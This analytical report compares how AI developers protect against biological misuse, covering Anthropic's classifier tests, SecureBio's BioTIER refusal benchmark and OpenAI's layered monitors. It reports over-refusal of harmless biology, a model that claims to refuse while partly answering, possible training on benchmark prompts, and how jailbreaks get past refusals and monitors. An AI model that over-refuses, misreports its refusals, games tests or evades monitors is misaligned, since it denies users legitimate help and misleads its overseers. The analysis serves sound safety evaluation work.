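|---|---|---|
| Invited testing | Early version | 405 people, over 3,000 hours |
| Public challenge | Earlier version | People, with chemical questions |
| Automated robustness tests | Release candidate | Known or recorded jailbreaks |
| Pre-launch bounty | ASL-3 version, on an older model | People; numbers and hours unpublished |

Anthropic warned that it could not guarantee the same robustness in the deployed system. Its main reason for expecting the earlier results to apply was a direct comparison between the old and new classifiers. The company collected jailbreaks from an earlier bounty and kept those that had drawn out at least half the detail of a helpful-only answer. The older system, which had withstood thousands of hours of testing by hundreds of invited people, blocked 93.1% of these jailbreaks, while the release candidate blocked 98.3%. Anthropic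 reasoned that the newer system should hold up too, since it stopped more of the same attacks.

The comparison is useful, but it probably makes the new system look stronger than it is. People had written those attacks against an early version of the classifiers, adjusting them to what that version let through. Nobody had yet had a chance to adjust them to the release candidate, which could stop nearly all of them and still have weaknesses that only people attacking it directly would be likely to find. Anthropic also gave no score on this set for the classifiers in the public challenge, where four people got past them on all eight questions.

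The pre-launch bounty came closest to filling this gap, because people attacked the new classifiers directly. Outsiders don't have that programme's hours or participant numbers, so they can't compare it with the 3,000 hours of the invited study and have to trust Anthropic's summary.

### From test results to a forecast

Anthropic considered its most important threat to be a universal jailbreak that anyone could find with an internet search. It predicted that an effective one would generally be available on no more than one day in every five to ten, a claim specific enough for outsiders to check.

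The share of days with a working public jailbreak, which Anthropic forecast, is roughly the average repair time divided by the average time between new jailbreaks. Anthropic expected many repairs to take between one and ten days. For the forecast to hold, a new public jailbreak could appear every five to ten days if each repair took one day, but only every 50 to 100 days if each took ten. Anthropic had evidence about repair times and about how hard jailbreaks are to find, but it did not publish an estimate of how often new ones would become public.

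Even if the forecast is right, some misuse would still be possible. A two-month project would include six to twelve days on which a public jailbreak worked. Clymer and colleagues' experts guessed that a novice could use about three answers a day, or 18 to 36 over those days. In Anthropic's threat model, the novice asks dozens of questions, which is uncomfortably close to those totals. However, the novice would have to notice each jailbreak before Anthropic fixed it, and the company expected the answers to be at least somewhat degraded.

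In December 2025, AISI reported that its experts could jailbreak every system they examined. This finding is more relevant to another possibility Anthropic considered, that an attacker finds a jailbreak and keeps it secret. It does not refute the forecast, which covers only jailbreaks available to the public. The average of 50 hours in the public challenge is little more than a working week, a short delay for a skilled person in a project that takes months. Anthropic argues that bounty hunters or other testers would probably find the same weakness first, and that the company would then fix it.

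Anthropic also judged it unlikely that an attacker would buy a secret jailbreak, abuse a vetted customer's access, steal the model, or get substantial help from questions that seem harmless. It supported these judgments by describing its controls and gave no test results. A description may be enough for theft, which depends more on the company's security than on how its filters behave. It is weaker evidence for seemingly harmless questions, where Anthropic's only stated reason was that it had designed the classifiers to block such attempts.

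Anthropic promised to reassess its case at least once a year, to investigate any change that seriously weakened it within 30 days, and to test whether the safeguards worked consistently across its products. In August 2026, it disclosed that its biological classifiers had not run on 133 million contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Contractors are presumably a smaller group than the public and better known to the company, so the danger was probably lower than the number of chats suggests. Still, the gap began in the month the safeguards launched and lasted eleven months, and red-teaming the classifiers themselves would not have revealed it.

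### Biological safeguards since Opus 4

Anthropic's newer models have much broader biological filters. Opus 4's classifiers blocked a narrow range of information, whereas Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with nearly all biology blocked, and Anthropic only partly relaxed this in August. The company's concern had also shifted to sophisticated groups that know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research, and it cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain chemical or biological weapons programmes.

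This attacker does not fit the 2025 argument well. A trained scientist may need only a few answers, possibly on dual-use subjects that the original classifiers were meant to allow. Broader filters are a reasonable response, but the published tests of the Opus 4 classifiers provide little evidence about how well broader filters work.

Anthropic also rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. It now commits to publishing regular Risk Reports that "quantify risk across all our deployed models", which is more than it thought possible in May 2025. An April amendment allows the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its board, to request an outside review of these reports and approve the reviewers. This partly answers the objection that Anthropic judges its own evidence, though the Trust is part of the company's governance.

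The newest evidence comes mostly from system cards, the test reports Anthropic publishes with each model. The cards now use two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts a group would need to develop a new one.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released that September, places the model at CB-1 but below CB-2, with some uncertainty. Anthropic therefore kept the biological safeguards from Fable 5. The card has separate sections on how much harmful cybersecurity work the safeguards cover and how well they withstand attack, but no equivalent for biology. Its chapter on chemical and biological risk covers the model's capabilities.

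Anthropic reached the same judgment three weeks later in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, and gave that model the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. It reported that Opus 5.5 handled long conversations about biological weapons better than Opus 5 had. This safeguard result is based on the model's responses to a set of test conversations, whereas the people in the 2025 challenge were trying much harder to get past the safeguards.

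The current models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out in November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same division as before between Fable for the public and Mythos for vetted organisations. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes biological results from the new system card, all about capability. In one exercise on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing their work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new or important.

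These results help show how much Fable's safeguards need to withhold, but they do not measure whether the safeguards succeed. Mowshowitz agreed that the model was still below CB-2 but wanted Anthropic to explain what score would have put it above. The question also matters for safeguards, because Anthropic both judged Fable 5.1 to be below CB-2 and decided to leave its biological safeguards unchanged.

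Outside evidence is beginning to appear, but it can quickly go out of date. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that the share of harmless biology prompts one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57% in early November. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) lists biological misuse among the kinds of activity the company had disrupted since the previous December.

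## BioTIER: a refusal benchmark run on 52 models

Anthropic's report on Opus 4 covered one product, and Anthropic did most of the testing itself. Comparing companies requires sending all their models the same requests and grading the replies the same way. SecureBio did this in the spring and summer of 2026. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 542 biology prompts and reports how 52 models from ten developers responded.

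BioTIER stands for Biological Targeted Information for Exclusion and Refusal. The name includes "Exclusion" because developers can also use the benchmark's categories to decide what to leave out of a model's training data. Some prompts ask for dangerous information and others are harmless, so the results show both missed refusals and over-refusal.

### Deciding what to refuse, and to whom

SecureBio developed the categories with RAND, the British think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience, and other specialists. The three categories group biological information by how much harm it could do and how much scientists need it.

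| Set | Prompts | Who should get an answer |
|---|---:|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Nobody, except specialists checking that safeguards work |
| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | 149 | Vetted researchers with institutional oversight |
| Related Biology | 144 | Everyone |

Marshall and colleagues score every model by the policy they recommend for the general public. Under that policy, a model should refuse all 398 prompts in the top two rows (BioTIER-refuse) and answer the 144 in the bottom row (BioTIER-permit).

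When one refusal rate combines the two sets, a score in the sixties is hard to interpret without knowing who can use the model and how it did on each set. A model offered only to vetted biologists would refuse 249 of the 398 prompts, or about 63%, if it followed SecureBio's recommendations perfectly. A public model could get the same score while answering more than a third of the most dangerous prompts.

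Fifteen specialists wrote the prompts by hand. All had doctorates and worked in virology, microbiology, biosecurity or a related field. Each prompt went through three rounds of review and needed the reviewers' agreement. The team then had language models rate the prompts for detail, creativity, practicality and the skill they implied, and wrote more prompts where it found gaps.

The writers also varied the length, tone and directness of the requests, and some prompts name no pathogen. This makes it harder for a model to score well just by reacting to alarming words. The imagined users range from novices to experts, a wider span than in Anthropic's 2025 argument.

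A separate label marks the 174 prompts in BioTIER-refuse that involve pathogens or toxins on government control lists. A developer could use the label to keep refusing those requests even from vetted researchers.

The harmless prompts cover 24 themes, with six prompts each. Fourteen themes are ordinary biology, such as immunology and stem cells. The other ten consist of general questions about sensitive subjects, such as the diplomatic history of biological weapons programmes. SecureBio included these because safe and dangerous questions are hardest to tell apart in such subjects.

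However, the harmless prompts are also shorter, less creative and more conceptual on average than the dangerous ones, which Marshall and colleagues attribute mainly to the boundary themes. A model that answered brief general questions and refused long practical ones would do fairly well on both parts of the benchmark, even if it were poor at recognising danger. Pairing each dangerous prompt with a harmless one of similar length and detail would have better tested whether models can recognise danger.

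### How SecureBio graded the replies

SecureBio gave each model one prompt at a time, with no tools, worked examples or follow-up. It used the highest reasoning setting available to the public, or allowed a large amount of reasoning text. Because a model can answer a prompt one time and refuse it the next, the team sent each prompt ten times and averaged the results. This produced more than 280,000 replies across the 52 models, too many for people to read.

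SecureBio counted an exchange as a refusal if the provider's system reported blocking it, so the score covers system-level filters as well as model-level refusal. Three small language models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, graded the remaining replies by majority vote, and all three agreed in about 96% of cases.

Graders counted a reply as an answer if it contained the specific information the user had asked for, even if the reply was incomplete or full of warnings. They counted it as a refusal if it offered only general background or information on a related subject. An empty reply also counted as a refusal, unless the model's visible reasoning contained the information.

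Under these rules, a harmless reply from a fallback model counts as a refusal. Grading the content also avoids counting a reply as a refusal just because it claims to be one. When SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 on other biology tasks in April 2026, the model sometimes said it was refusing and then gave part of the solution anyway.

### Refusal across the 52 models

Refusal rates on the 398 dangerous and dual-use prompts ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate, and eight Anthropic models exceeded 90%. Most full-size models in OpenAI's GPT-5 generation, along with xAI's Grok reasoning models, fell between about 65% and 80%. Among open-weight models, OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B had the highest rate, at 47.1%. This variation matters because one company's strict refusals achieve little if a similarly capable model from another company will answer.

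A low score is less worrying for a weak model, whose answers may be wrong or useless, and many of the low scorers are old or small. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, refused only 41.1% of the prompts. Marshall and colleagues attribute this to Anthropic's policy of reserving the strongest safeguards for its most capable models. That policy is defensible here if Anthropic has judged Haiku's abilities correctly, but a refusal benchmark doesn't measure those abilities.

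Size does not reliably predict refusal either. GPT-5 refused 73.4% of the prompts and the smaller GPT-5 mini refused 46.9%, but GPT-5 nano, the smallest of the three, refused 59.6%.

SecureBio also compared which prompts each model refused. About 61% of the variation between models reflected how often they refuse in general. Another 10% reflected differences in the kinds of prompts they refuse, which were linked to how practical or conceptual a prompt was. Anthropic's models were more likely than other companies' to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones.

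Where a company draws that line affects some users more than others. In its April tests, SecureBio found that the pre-release GPT-5.5 tended to discuss dual-use subjects at a high level while withholding practical detail. SecureBio thought this would probably limit the help a novice could get but might still help an experienced person, who needs direction more than instructions. Refusing conceptual questions would give experienced people less help, but it would also turn away more students and policy researchers.

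Anthropic's lead may also partly reflect its agreement with SecureBio about which subjects are dangerous. The company consulted SecureBio when deciding which threats its 2025 safeguards should address. A developer that was equally careful but had a different list of dangerous subjects would score lower when tested against SecureBio's list.

### The cost in harmless questions

Most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. The models that refused most were the clearest exceptions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3%, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%, and Anthropic's other highly protected models answered between 86.3% and 89.4%.

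SecureBio emphasises that the refused questions were mostly near the boundary and concludes that these models misjudge where danger begins rather than refusing biology indiscriminately. The published counts support this, but Sonnet 4.6 also refused ordinary biology questions often enough that a student would probably not see the problem as limited to the boundary. It refused 33 harmless prompts in at least seven of ten runs. These were 23 of the 60 boundary prompts (38%) and 10 of the 84 prompts on ordinary biology (12%). For Opus 4.7 the corresponding rates were 35% and 8%.

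SecureBio describes over-refusal as a problem for only a minority of models. This is hard to reconcile with the complaints of working biologists such as Patrick Boyle, but the difference has at least two explanations. The study does not include Fable 5, and SecureBio's later tracking found an Anthropic model that answered far fewer harmless prompts than any model in the July results.

The other reason is how BioTIER scores refusals. Much of a professional's work could fall into the dual-use set, which SecureBio wants public models to refuse and vetted researchers to be able to access. If a virologist without special access asks a dual-use question for a good reason, BioTIER counts a refusal as correct. It measures over-refusal only on subjects that SecureBio considers safe for everyone, so it will miss some refusals that hinder legitimate research.

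It is still unclear how much over-refusal developers must accept in return for strong protection. Marshall and colleagues argue that a model can become safer without becoming less useful, and Gemini 3.1 Pro is a good example. After Google strengthened its safeguards following release, the model refused many more dangerous prompts with almost no change on harmless ones, though it still refused only 73.5% of the dangerous ones. This is encouraging for developers whose models are in the middle of the range, but of the 52 models tested, every one that refused more than 90% of the dangerous prompts also refused more than 10% of the harmless ones.

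### What an average hides

A model that refuses 95% of 398 prompts still answers about 20 of them, and it matters a good deal whether those 20 are scattered across biology or concentrated in one area.

In the four models with the highest refusal rates, one of BioTIER-refuse's 29 themes accounted for between 42% and 45% of the misses, whereas an even spread would put about 3% in each. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt in this one theme. Marshall and colleagues published these figures without identifying the theme, because naming it would reveal where safeguards are weakest.

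A model's 95% average is close to meaningless for someone interested in that subject. The average also depends on how many prompts the benchmark has on each theme. Twice as many prompts on the weak theme would have lowered every leading model's score, even with the same safeguards. Without that theme, the models would have looked considerably safer, and the results would not have shown the gap.

Marshall and colleagues call the theme a blind spot, and it may well be one. Nearly every company permits it, and developers might have trained their filters on similar lists of dangerous subjects that all omitted it. Some might instead have considered the subject and decided it was safe enough. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that sorting prompts by danger involves subjective judgment and that experts may disagree about cases near a threshold. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right while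 the theme stays anonymous. SecureBio plans to write a larger set of prompts for themes like this one and give developers the results, so each company would at least have to decide whether to permit them.

The finding also complicates SecureBio's hope that developers will adopt a common minimum standard. A shared standard would close gaps that exist only because some companies are more lenient than others, but it could also lead every developer to make the same omission. Marshall and colleagues recognise this risk and recommend revising the categories regularly and testing them with a variety of attacks.

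When SecureBio counted the prompts a model had missed, it treated a prompt as refused if the model declined it in at least seven of ten runs. A model could therefore answer a prompt three times in ten and still pass. This threshold is reasonable for describing a model's usual behaviour, but lenient for information that nobody is supposed to get.

### The same models a few weeks later

SecureBio tested most of the models in April and May 2026. On 2 July it repeated the test on leading models from four companies, using the same prompts and grading.

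| Model | First run | Refusal, first run | Refusal, 2 July | Change (points) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 94.9% | 95.0% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 May | 45.5% | 73.5% | +28 |
| Grok 4.20 | 12 May | 80.2% | 68.0% | −12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 May | 67.2% | 52.3% | −15 |

The ranking below Claude changed between the two tests. In May, Grok was well ahead of GPT-5.5, and Gemini was last. By July, Gemini had passed both. These changes are unlikely to be due to chance, because SecureBio ran each prompt ten times and each model's results moved in a consistent direction across many themes. The evidence that Claude stayed steady is slightly weaker than it looks, because its two tests were only five weeks apart, while the other models' tests were more than seven weeks apart.

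The cause is clearest for Gemini. Blocks by Google's API accounted for none of its refusals in May and almost all of them in July, so Google had evidently put a filter in front of the model without changing the model's name. For GPT-5.5 and Grok, Marshall and colleagues report shifts in how refusals were divided between the filter and the model, but do not establish why protection fell. The companies might have narrowed their filters to reduce complaints, or weakened them by accident. On harmless prompts, all four models stayed within about two points of their earlier scores, so if the aim was to reduce over-refusal, BioTIER detected little benefit.

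For its April assessment of GPT-5.5, SecureBio had tested a version with OpenAI's biology filter switched off. That version refused fewer dangerous prompts than GPT-5.4, which SecureBio had tested with its filter on. Because this difference made the scores hard to compare, SecureBio declined to draw any conclusion about how well GPT-5.5 would refuse once deployed.

These shifts are a problem for any developer that tests safeguards as part of the release process. A drop of 12 or 15 points in under eight weeks could occur and reverse between yearly reassessments like those Anthropic promised in 2025. SecureBio now runs a public tracker that it updates as new models appear, but the tracker can show a change only if someone repeats the test.

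### Scores from other testers

SecureBio gives developers access to the prompts on request, and some have published their own results. Meta has published the highest refusal rates. Its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) gives 97.7% for Muse Spark 1.1 and 98.0% for the previous version, both higher than any model in SecureBio's study. The report defines "Muse Spark 1.1" as the model without its system-level guardrails, so if Meta used the name consistently, the model reached 97.7% through trained refusal alone.

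Meta's summary of results has no BioTIER score for harmless prompts. It shows a 4.8% false-refusal rate on a general over-refusal benchmark, but that benchmark isn't specific to biology. Without the BioTIER score, it's unclear whether Muse Spark is the first model to combine very high refusal with few mistakes on harmless biology prompts, or whether it resembles Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Open-weight models have improved as well. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares the company's first open-weight model with 12 other open models. Beam refused 64.6% of the dangerous and dual-use prompts and answered 97.2% of the harmless ones. Muse Glimmer refused more, at 77.1%, and GPT-oss-120B slightly less, at 61.3%. The other ten refused at most 35.9%.

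Reflection AI also reported Beam's score for each set. Beam refused 62.9% of the most dangerous prompts and 67.3% of the dual-use ones. The difference is small, but a developer that followed SecureBio's categories would want a model to refuse the most dangerous prompts much more often than the dual-use ones.

Reflection also measured the trade-off between refusal and usefulness while training Beam, using its own general safety test. It first trained a separate version of the model for safety, rewarding it for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. During that stage, refusal of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms, but answers to harmless ones fell by 10.5%. Reflection then trained the final model to combine this version's behaviour with that of another version trained for general ability. This recovered most of the lost helpfulness but gave up about half of the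 gain in refusal. The final balance therefore also depended on a training stage whose main purpose was not safety.

Scores from different testers do not fit together neatly, as the models that more than one group tested show.

| Model | SecureBio | Another tester |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9%, then 95.0% | 94.9% (Meta) |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2%, then 52.3% | 69.2% (Meta) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5%, then 73.5% | 57.7% (Meta) |
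| GPT-oss-120B | 47.1% | 61.3% (Reflection AI) |

Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* gives another figure for Gemini, 61.5%. If the companies ran their tests at different times, changes to Google's filter could explain some of the spread.

They cannot account for the 14-point gap on GPT-oss-120B, whose published files stay the same. That gap probably comes from how the two groups ran the test. Reflection AI used three runs per prompt where SecureBio used ten, and its graders were three different models, including GPT-oss-120B itself. Neither group tested which difference mattered, and there may have been others, such as the hosting service.

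This makes it risky to compare numbers across reports. Beam's reported score of 64.6% is 17.5 points higher than July's best open-weight result, 47.1%, but Beam led that model by 3.3 points in the only test that included both.

### A single question, asked politely

BioTIER measures how a model responds when someone asks for information once, in English, without trying to get around the safeguards. Marshall and colleagues warn that a model with a high score could still be vulnerable to longer conversations, jailbreaks or requests in other languages. SecureBio plans to add tests of all three.

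BioTIER also doesn't measure whether answers are correct or useful, so a vague, mistaken reply to a dangerous prompt counts against a model as much as accurate instructions would. This matters most for weaker models, whose answers are more likely to be wrong. SecureBio plans to grade answer quality too, which will need a more detailed rubric and probably more human experts.

Marshall and colleagues suggest reading the results as an upper limit on access to information, since some of the answers will be useless. That is right for a person who asks each question once and gives up after a refusal, but a more persistent user might get information that the benchmark records as refused. The time-based tests that Clymer and colleagues proposed are better suited to measuring what persistent users can get, although they are much slower and more expensive to run on 52 models.

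Developers have access to the prompts, so a company could also train its model to refuse them, or ones very like them, and raise its score without improving protection elsewhere. SecureBio has kept some prompts back to detect this, because a model that had memorised the shared prompts would do noticeably worse on the hidden ones. The check would be less effective against a company that trained heavily on SecureBio's published list of themes, because its model would also do better on hidden prompts about those themes.

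Several AI companies helped pay for the benchmark, alongside the philanthropic funders Sentinel Bio and Coefficient Giving. Marshall and colleagues do not name the companies. They state that funders had no part in choosing the categories, writing the prompts or analysing the results, and did not see the paper before submission.

A model with a middling refusal rate can still resist attacks well. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a refusal rate of 66% on BioTIER, with 99% of safe prompts answered, yet GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that withstood every attack in FAR.AI's July tests. OpenAI may have chosen to protect a narrower range of subjects than SecureBio recommends and to defend that range well. Conversely, a model trained to refuse nearly everything on SecureBio's list would rank far above GPT-5.6 Sol on BioTIER, even if the simplest jailbreak worked on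 it.

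## OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra: the company's tests and an outside test

When SecureBio ran BioTIER on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model refused 66.2% of the dangerous and dual-use prompts. In OpenAI's own tests, the same model responded safely to 94.3% of severe biology requests, even without its filters. Both figures appear in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the test report for a more capable model that OpenAI released in September 2026. Because the card describes each layer of OpenAI's safeguards separately, readers can work out much of the reason for the difference.

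### The threat OpenAI has in mind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, has two thresholds for biological risk. The High threshold concerns a novice trying to use a known pathogen, and the Critical one an expert trying to create a new pathogen.

In July 2025 OpenAI began treating ChatGPT agent, a product that could carry out tasks for users, as High, and it soon did the same with GPT-5. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called the decision precautionary. Anthropic had given much the same reason in May for its stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4.

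A year later, the models knew much more biology. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited group of trusted organisations in June 2026. SecureBio found that it outscored every human expert on each of four knowledge benchmarks. On a test of facts that only a handful of specialists know, it scored 68%, about nine percentage points more than GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra still fell short of the Critical threshold on all four tests OpenAI uses for that level. But OpenAI has begun preparing for a model that crosses it, and held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists to help decide which abilities to monitor and which safeguards to add.

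At the High level, OpenAI expects an attacker to probe a model persistently for dual-use information. It worries less about a single answer that slips past one layer, because it thinks an attacker would need repeated, tailored help as problems arose. It therefore designs the safeguards on its public products to create "meaningful friction". Anthropic based its 2025 argument on a similar assumption, and both companies' reasoning is open to the objection that a trained scientist might need only a few answers. OpenAI doesn't say how much friction would be enough. Its Safety Advisory Group and leadership made that judgment from a longer internal report.

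The evidence OpenAI published for Astra varies a lot from layer to layer.

| Layer | Published biology evidence |
|---|---|
| Trained refusal | Refusal rates and two kinds of jailbreak test |
| Two-tier monitor | Offline tests on examples checked by experts |
| Activation classifiers | No separate result |
| Account enforcement | Description only |
| Trusted access | Description only |
| All layers together | Red-teaming and SecureBio's BioTIER test |

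### Trained refusal on its own

OpenAI trains Astra to refuse separately from training its classifiers, so that the two are less likely to fail on the same requests. This follows the Frontier Model Forum's advice about uncorrelated failures. OpenAI then tests the model alone, using synthetic requests that it held back from training, requests from red-teaming, and examples from real use. OpenAI reports the share of responses that passed:

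| Requests | What counts as a pass | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Severe | Safe response | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.998 |
| Dual-use | Safe response | 0.926 | 0.911 | 0.970 |
| Benign | No over-refusal | 0.917 | 0.989 | 0.978 |

Astra responded unsafely to 2 of every 1,000 severe requests, compared with 57 for Sol. On dual-use requests, unsafe responses fell from 89 to 30 per 1,000. Over-refusals doubled from 11 to 22 per 1,000, which OpenAI describes as a slight regression.

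Between GPT-5.5 and Sol, the scores had moved the other way. Over-refusals fell from 83 per 1,000 to 11, while unsafe responses rose slightly in both of the other categories. The table doesn't give the number of requests or a margin of error, so that small rise could be due to chance. The fall in over-refusals is large enough that OpenAI probably meant to make Sol more willing to discuss biology, and then made Astra slightly stricter.

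Astra also has a stricter refusal boundary, which OpenAI can switch on in high-risk settings. With it on, the model is meant to decline a wider range of dual-use requests. Astra scored 0.977 under this boundary, but that isn't comparable with the 0.970 in the table because the stricter boundary changes which responses count as safe.

None of these scores measures how well the refusals hold against someone trying to defeat them. To test that, OpenAI had other AI models write prompts designed to get past the refusals of earlier GPT models, then sent the same prompts to several models, again without their filters. One of these was GPT-6 Sol, which shares a name with GPT-5.6 Sol but is a later model and a cheaper relative of Astra.

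| Severe biology requests handled safely | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Refusal test | 94.3% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Fixed jailbreak test | 10.3% | 81.3% | 98.2% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's 10.3% comes from a test in which OpenAI used prompts meant to beat models of that generation and switched off the filters that would normally apply. The result therefore doesn't mean that nine in ten jailbreaks worked on the product.

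Astra's 98.2%, by contrast, probably overstates how well it resists attacks. The attacks were aimed at its predecessors, and OpenAI had trained Astra to resist attacks of this general kind. To check that the training generalised, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker whose work it had kept out of the training data. This is a sensible precaution against memorisation, but it doesn't replace testing by attackers who adapt to Astra itself. Anthropic's comparison of its old and new classifiers on old jailbreaks also lacked such testing.

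GPT-6 Sol and Astra did equally well on the refusal test, but 18.7% of the jailbreaks worked on GPT-6 Sol, compared with 1.8% on Astra. Refusal rates alone would not have revealed this difference in safety.

### Holding across every attempt

OpenAI's other jailbreak test uses attackers that probe the model over several turns, read its answers and change their approach. OpenAI reports what it calls the worst-case defender success rate. If the attackers get n attempts, the model succeeds only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of them.

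This is much harder to pass than an average. If the model held with the same probability s on every attempt, and the attempts were independent, the chance of holding throughout would be

P(holds n times) = sⁿ

A model that held 99% of the time would then have about a 37% chance of getting through 100 attempts, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

| Holds per attempt | Over 10 attempts | Over 100 | Over 1,000 |
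|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | under 0.001% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Raising the refusal rate from 99% to 99.9% would barely show on a chart of averages, but in this calculation the model could face ten times as many attempts with the same chance of refusing them all.

Real attempts are not independent, which can make the formula's estimate too high or too low. People repeat themselves, and an attack that has just failed will usually fail again. Suppose 1% of attack methods always work on a model and the rest never do. The average s is 99%, but someone who picks one method at random and uses it 100 times has only a 1% chance of success, while the formula predicts 63%. More generally, if s varies between methods, the average of sⁿ is at least as large as the average s raised to the power n. Calculating from the average therefore makes the model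 look weaker than it is against people who don't change their approach.

Attackers who learn have the opposite effect. They learn something from each reply about what the model will accept, so their later attempts tend to be better than their first. Once a method works, they can reuse it, which makes the next success much easier. Bans and repairs may then end the attack early. The formula can therefore err in either direction, and OpenAI is right to run adaptive attacks instead of calculating worst-case performance from an average.

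OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) used the same kind of measure in July. In September, OpenAI reported that Astra did better than earlier models against attackers that OpenAI had kept out of training and that differed considerably from the training attackers. This is good evidence that the gains extend beyond familiar attacks. However, the attackers came from OpenAI's own red-teaming exercises, so the test was only as demanding as those attackers.

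The measure also doesn't fully match OpenAI's account of the threat. It counts one unsafe answer as total failure, although OpenAI thinks a real attacker would need many. And the worst-case rate doesn't distinguish a model that gives one unsafe answer in 100 attempts from one that keeps answering once an attack has worked. Clymer and colleagues proposed a curve of fulfilled requests over time, which would show that difference.

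### Monitors and accounts

In the complete product, a two-tier monitor checks conversations while the model is responding. The first tier uses fast classifiers to detect whether the content concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If any classifier flags the content, it goes to the second tier, a slower language model trained to reason about OpenAI's list of threats. This model categorizes the response and blocks it if the risk is too high.

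Using a fast classifier first avoids running the slower model on every recipe and homework question, but the monitor can't catch harmful content that the first tier misses. If the first tier passed on 98% of harmful content and the second recognised 95% of what it received, the monitor would stop about 93% (0.98 × 0.95). Letting any one classifier trigger the second check is a reasonable way to reduce first-tier misses, because a false alarm there uses some computing time but doesn't by itself block the user.

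Activation classifiers, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5.6 Sol, examine the numerical activity inside the model as it writes. When the pattern suggests that a harmful answer may be coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen, runs a separate check, and then blocks the answer or lets it continue. The patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train new classifiers for each one. OpenAI pauses answers this way only for higher-risk uses, though classifiers of the same kind also feed the first tier of the monitor.

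The monitor is deliberately stricter than the model and blocks some help with dual-use laboratory work that Astra's training would allow. OpenAI tested it on borderline cases from real traffic, conversations that its investigators wanted it to catch, and synthetic examples. Specialists checked the test set. OpenAI says the reasoning monitor has "comparable performance to GPT-5.5", so this layer doesn't seem to have improved nearly as much as the model's own refusals.

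Account enforcement works over a longer period. When an account passes a risk threshold, OpenAI may review it automatically and sometimes by hand. It can add monitoring, apply stricter blocking, suggest that the user apply for trusted access, or suspend or ban the account. A company that builds products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each user, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the company's other users.

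This layer mainly limits the number of attempts. In the example above, which treats attempts as independent, a model that withstands 99% of attempts has a 90% chance of withstanding all of them if OpenAI closes the account after ten, compared with 37% after a hundred. The benefit shrinks if the person can open another account. OpenAI gives no figures for how quickly it catches such users or how often they return, and it concedes that account-level enforcement is "a coarse tool" where so much legitimate work is dual-use.

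### Trusted access in practice

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research programme gives vetted organisations some of the dual-use help that the public product blocks. OpenAI checks each applicant institution and its intended use, and keeps monitoring it after granting access. The highest-risk categories remain blocked for these organisations too. The programme is close to the policy SecureBio recommends.

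OpenAI hasn't published how much the programme changes what a biologist can do, but its equivalent programme for cybersecurity gives some idea of how large the change can be. Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that required it to demonstrate a security flaw by exploiting it when standard safeguards were on, and 92% with trusted access. Even with that access, it fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of arbitrary cyber requests, which extended well beyond the programme's purpose. If the biology programme works similarly, the model responds very differently to vetted laboratories and to the public, so the refusal rate for one group is a poor guide to the rate for the other.

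The biology programme accepts organisations rather than individuals, so it offers little to a student or an independent scientist whose question is legitimate but dual-use. It also moves some of the risk to the vetted group. OpenAI's cybersecurity threat model lists stolen accounts and work outside the approved purpose as dangers among trusted users, and there is no obvious reason why biology would be different. When OpenAI relaxes its filters for these users, protection depends more on the model's own refusals.

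### What the red teams found

Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours (in Nvidia A100 equivalents) on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, or about 80 years of work for a single A100. For Astra, OpenAI estimates 200,000 hours, but this covers only one part of the testing and excludes the computing used by the attacking models, so the two figures don't show that OpenAI tested Astra less. Its attackers had also become more efficient, which makes hours a poor measure of how thorough a search was.

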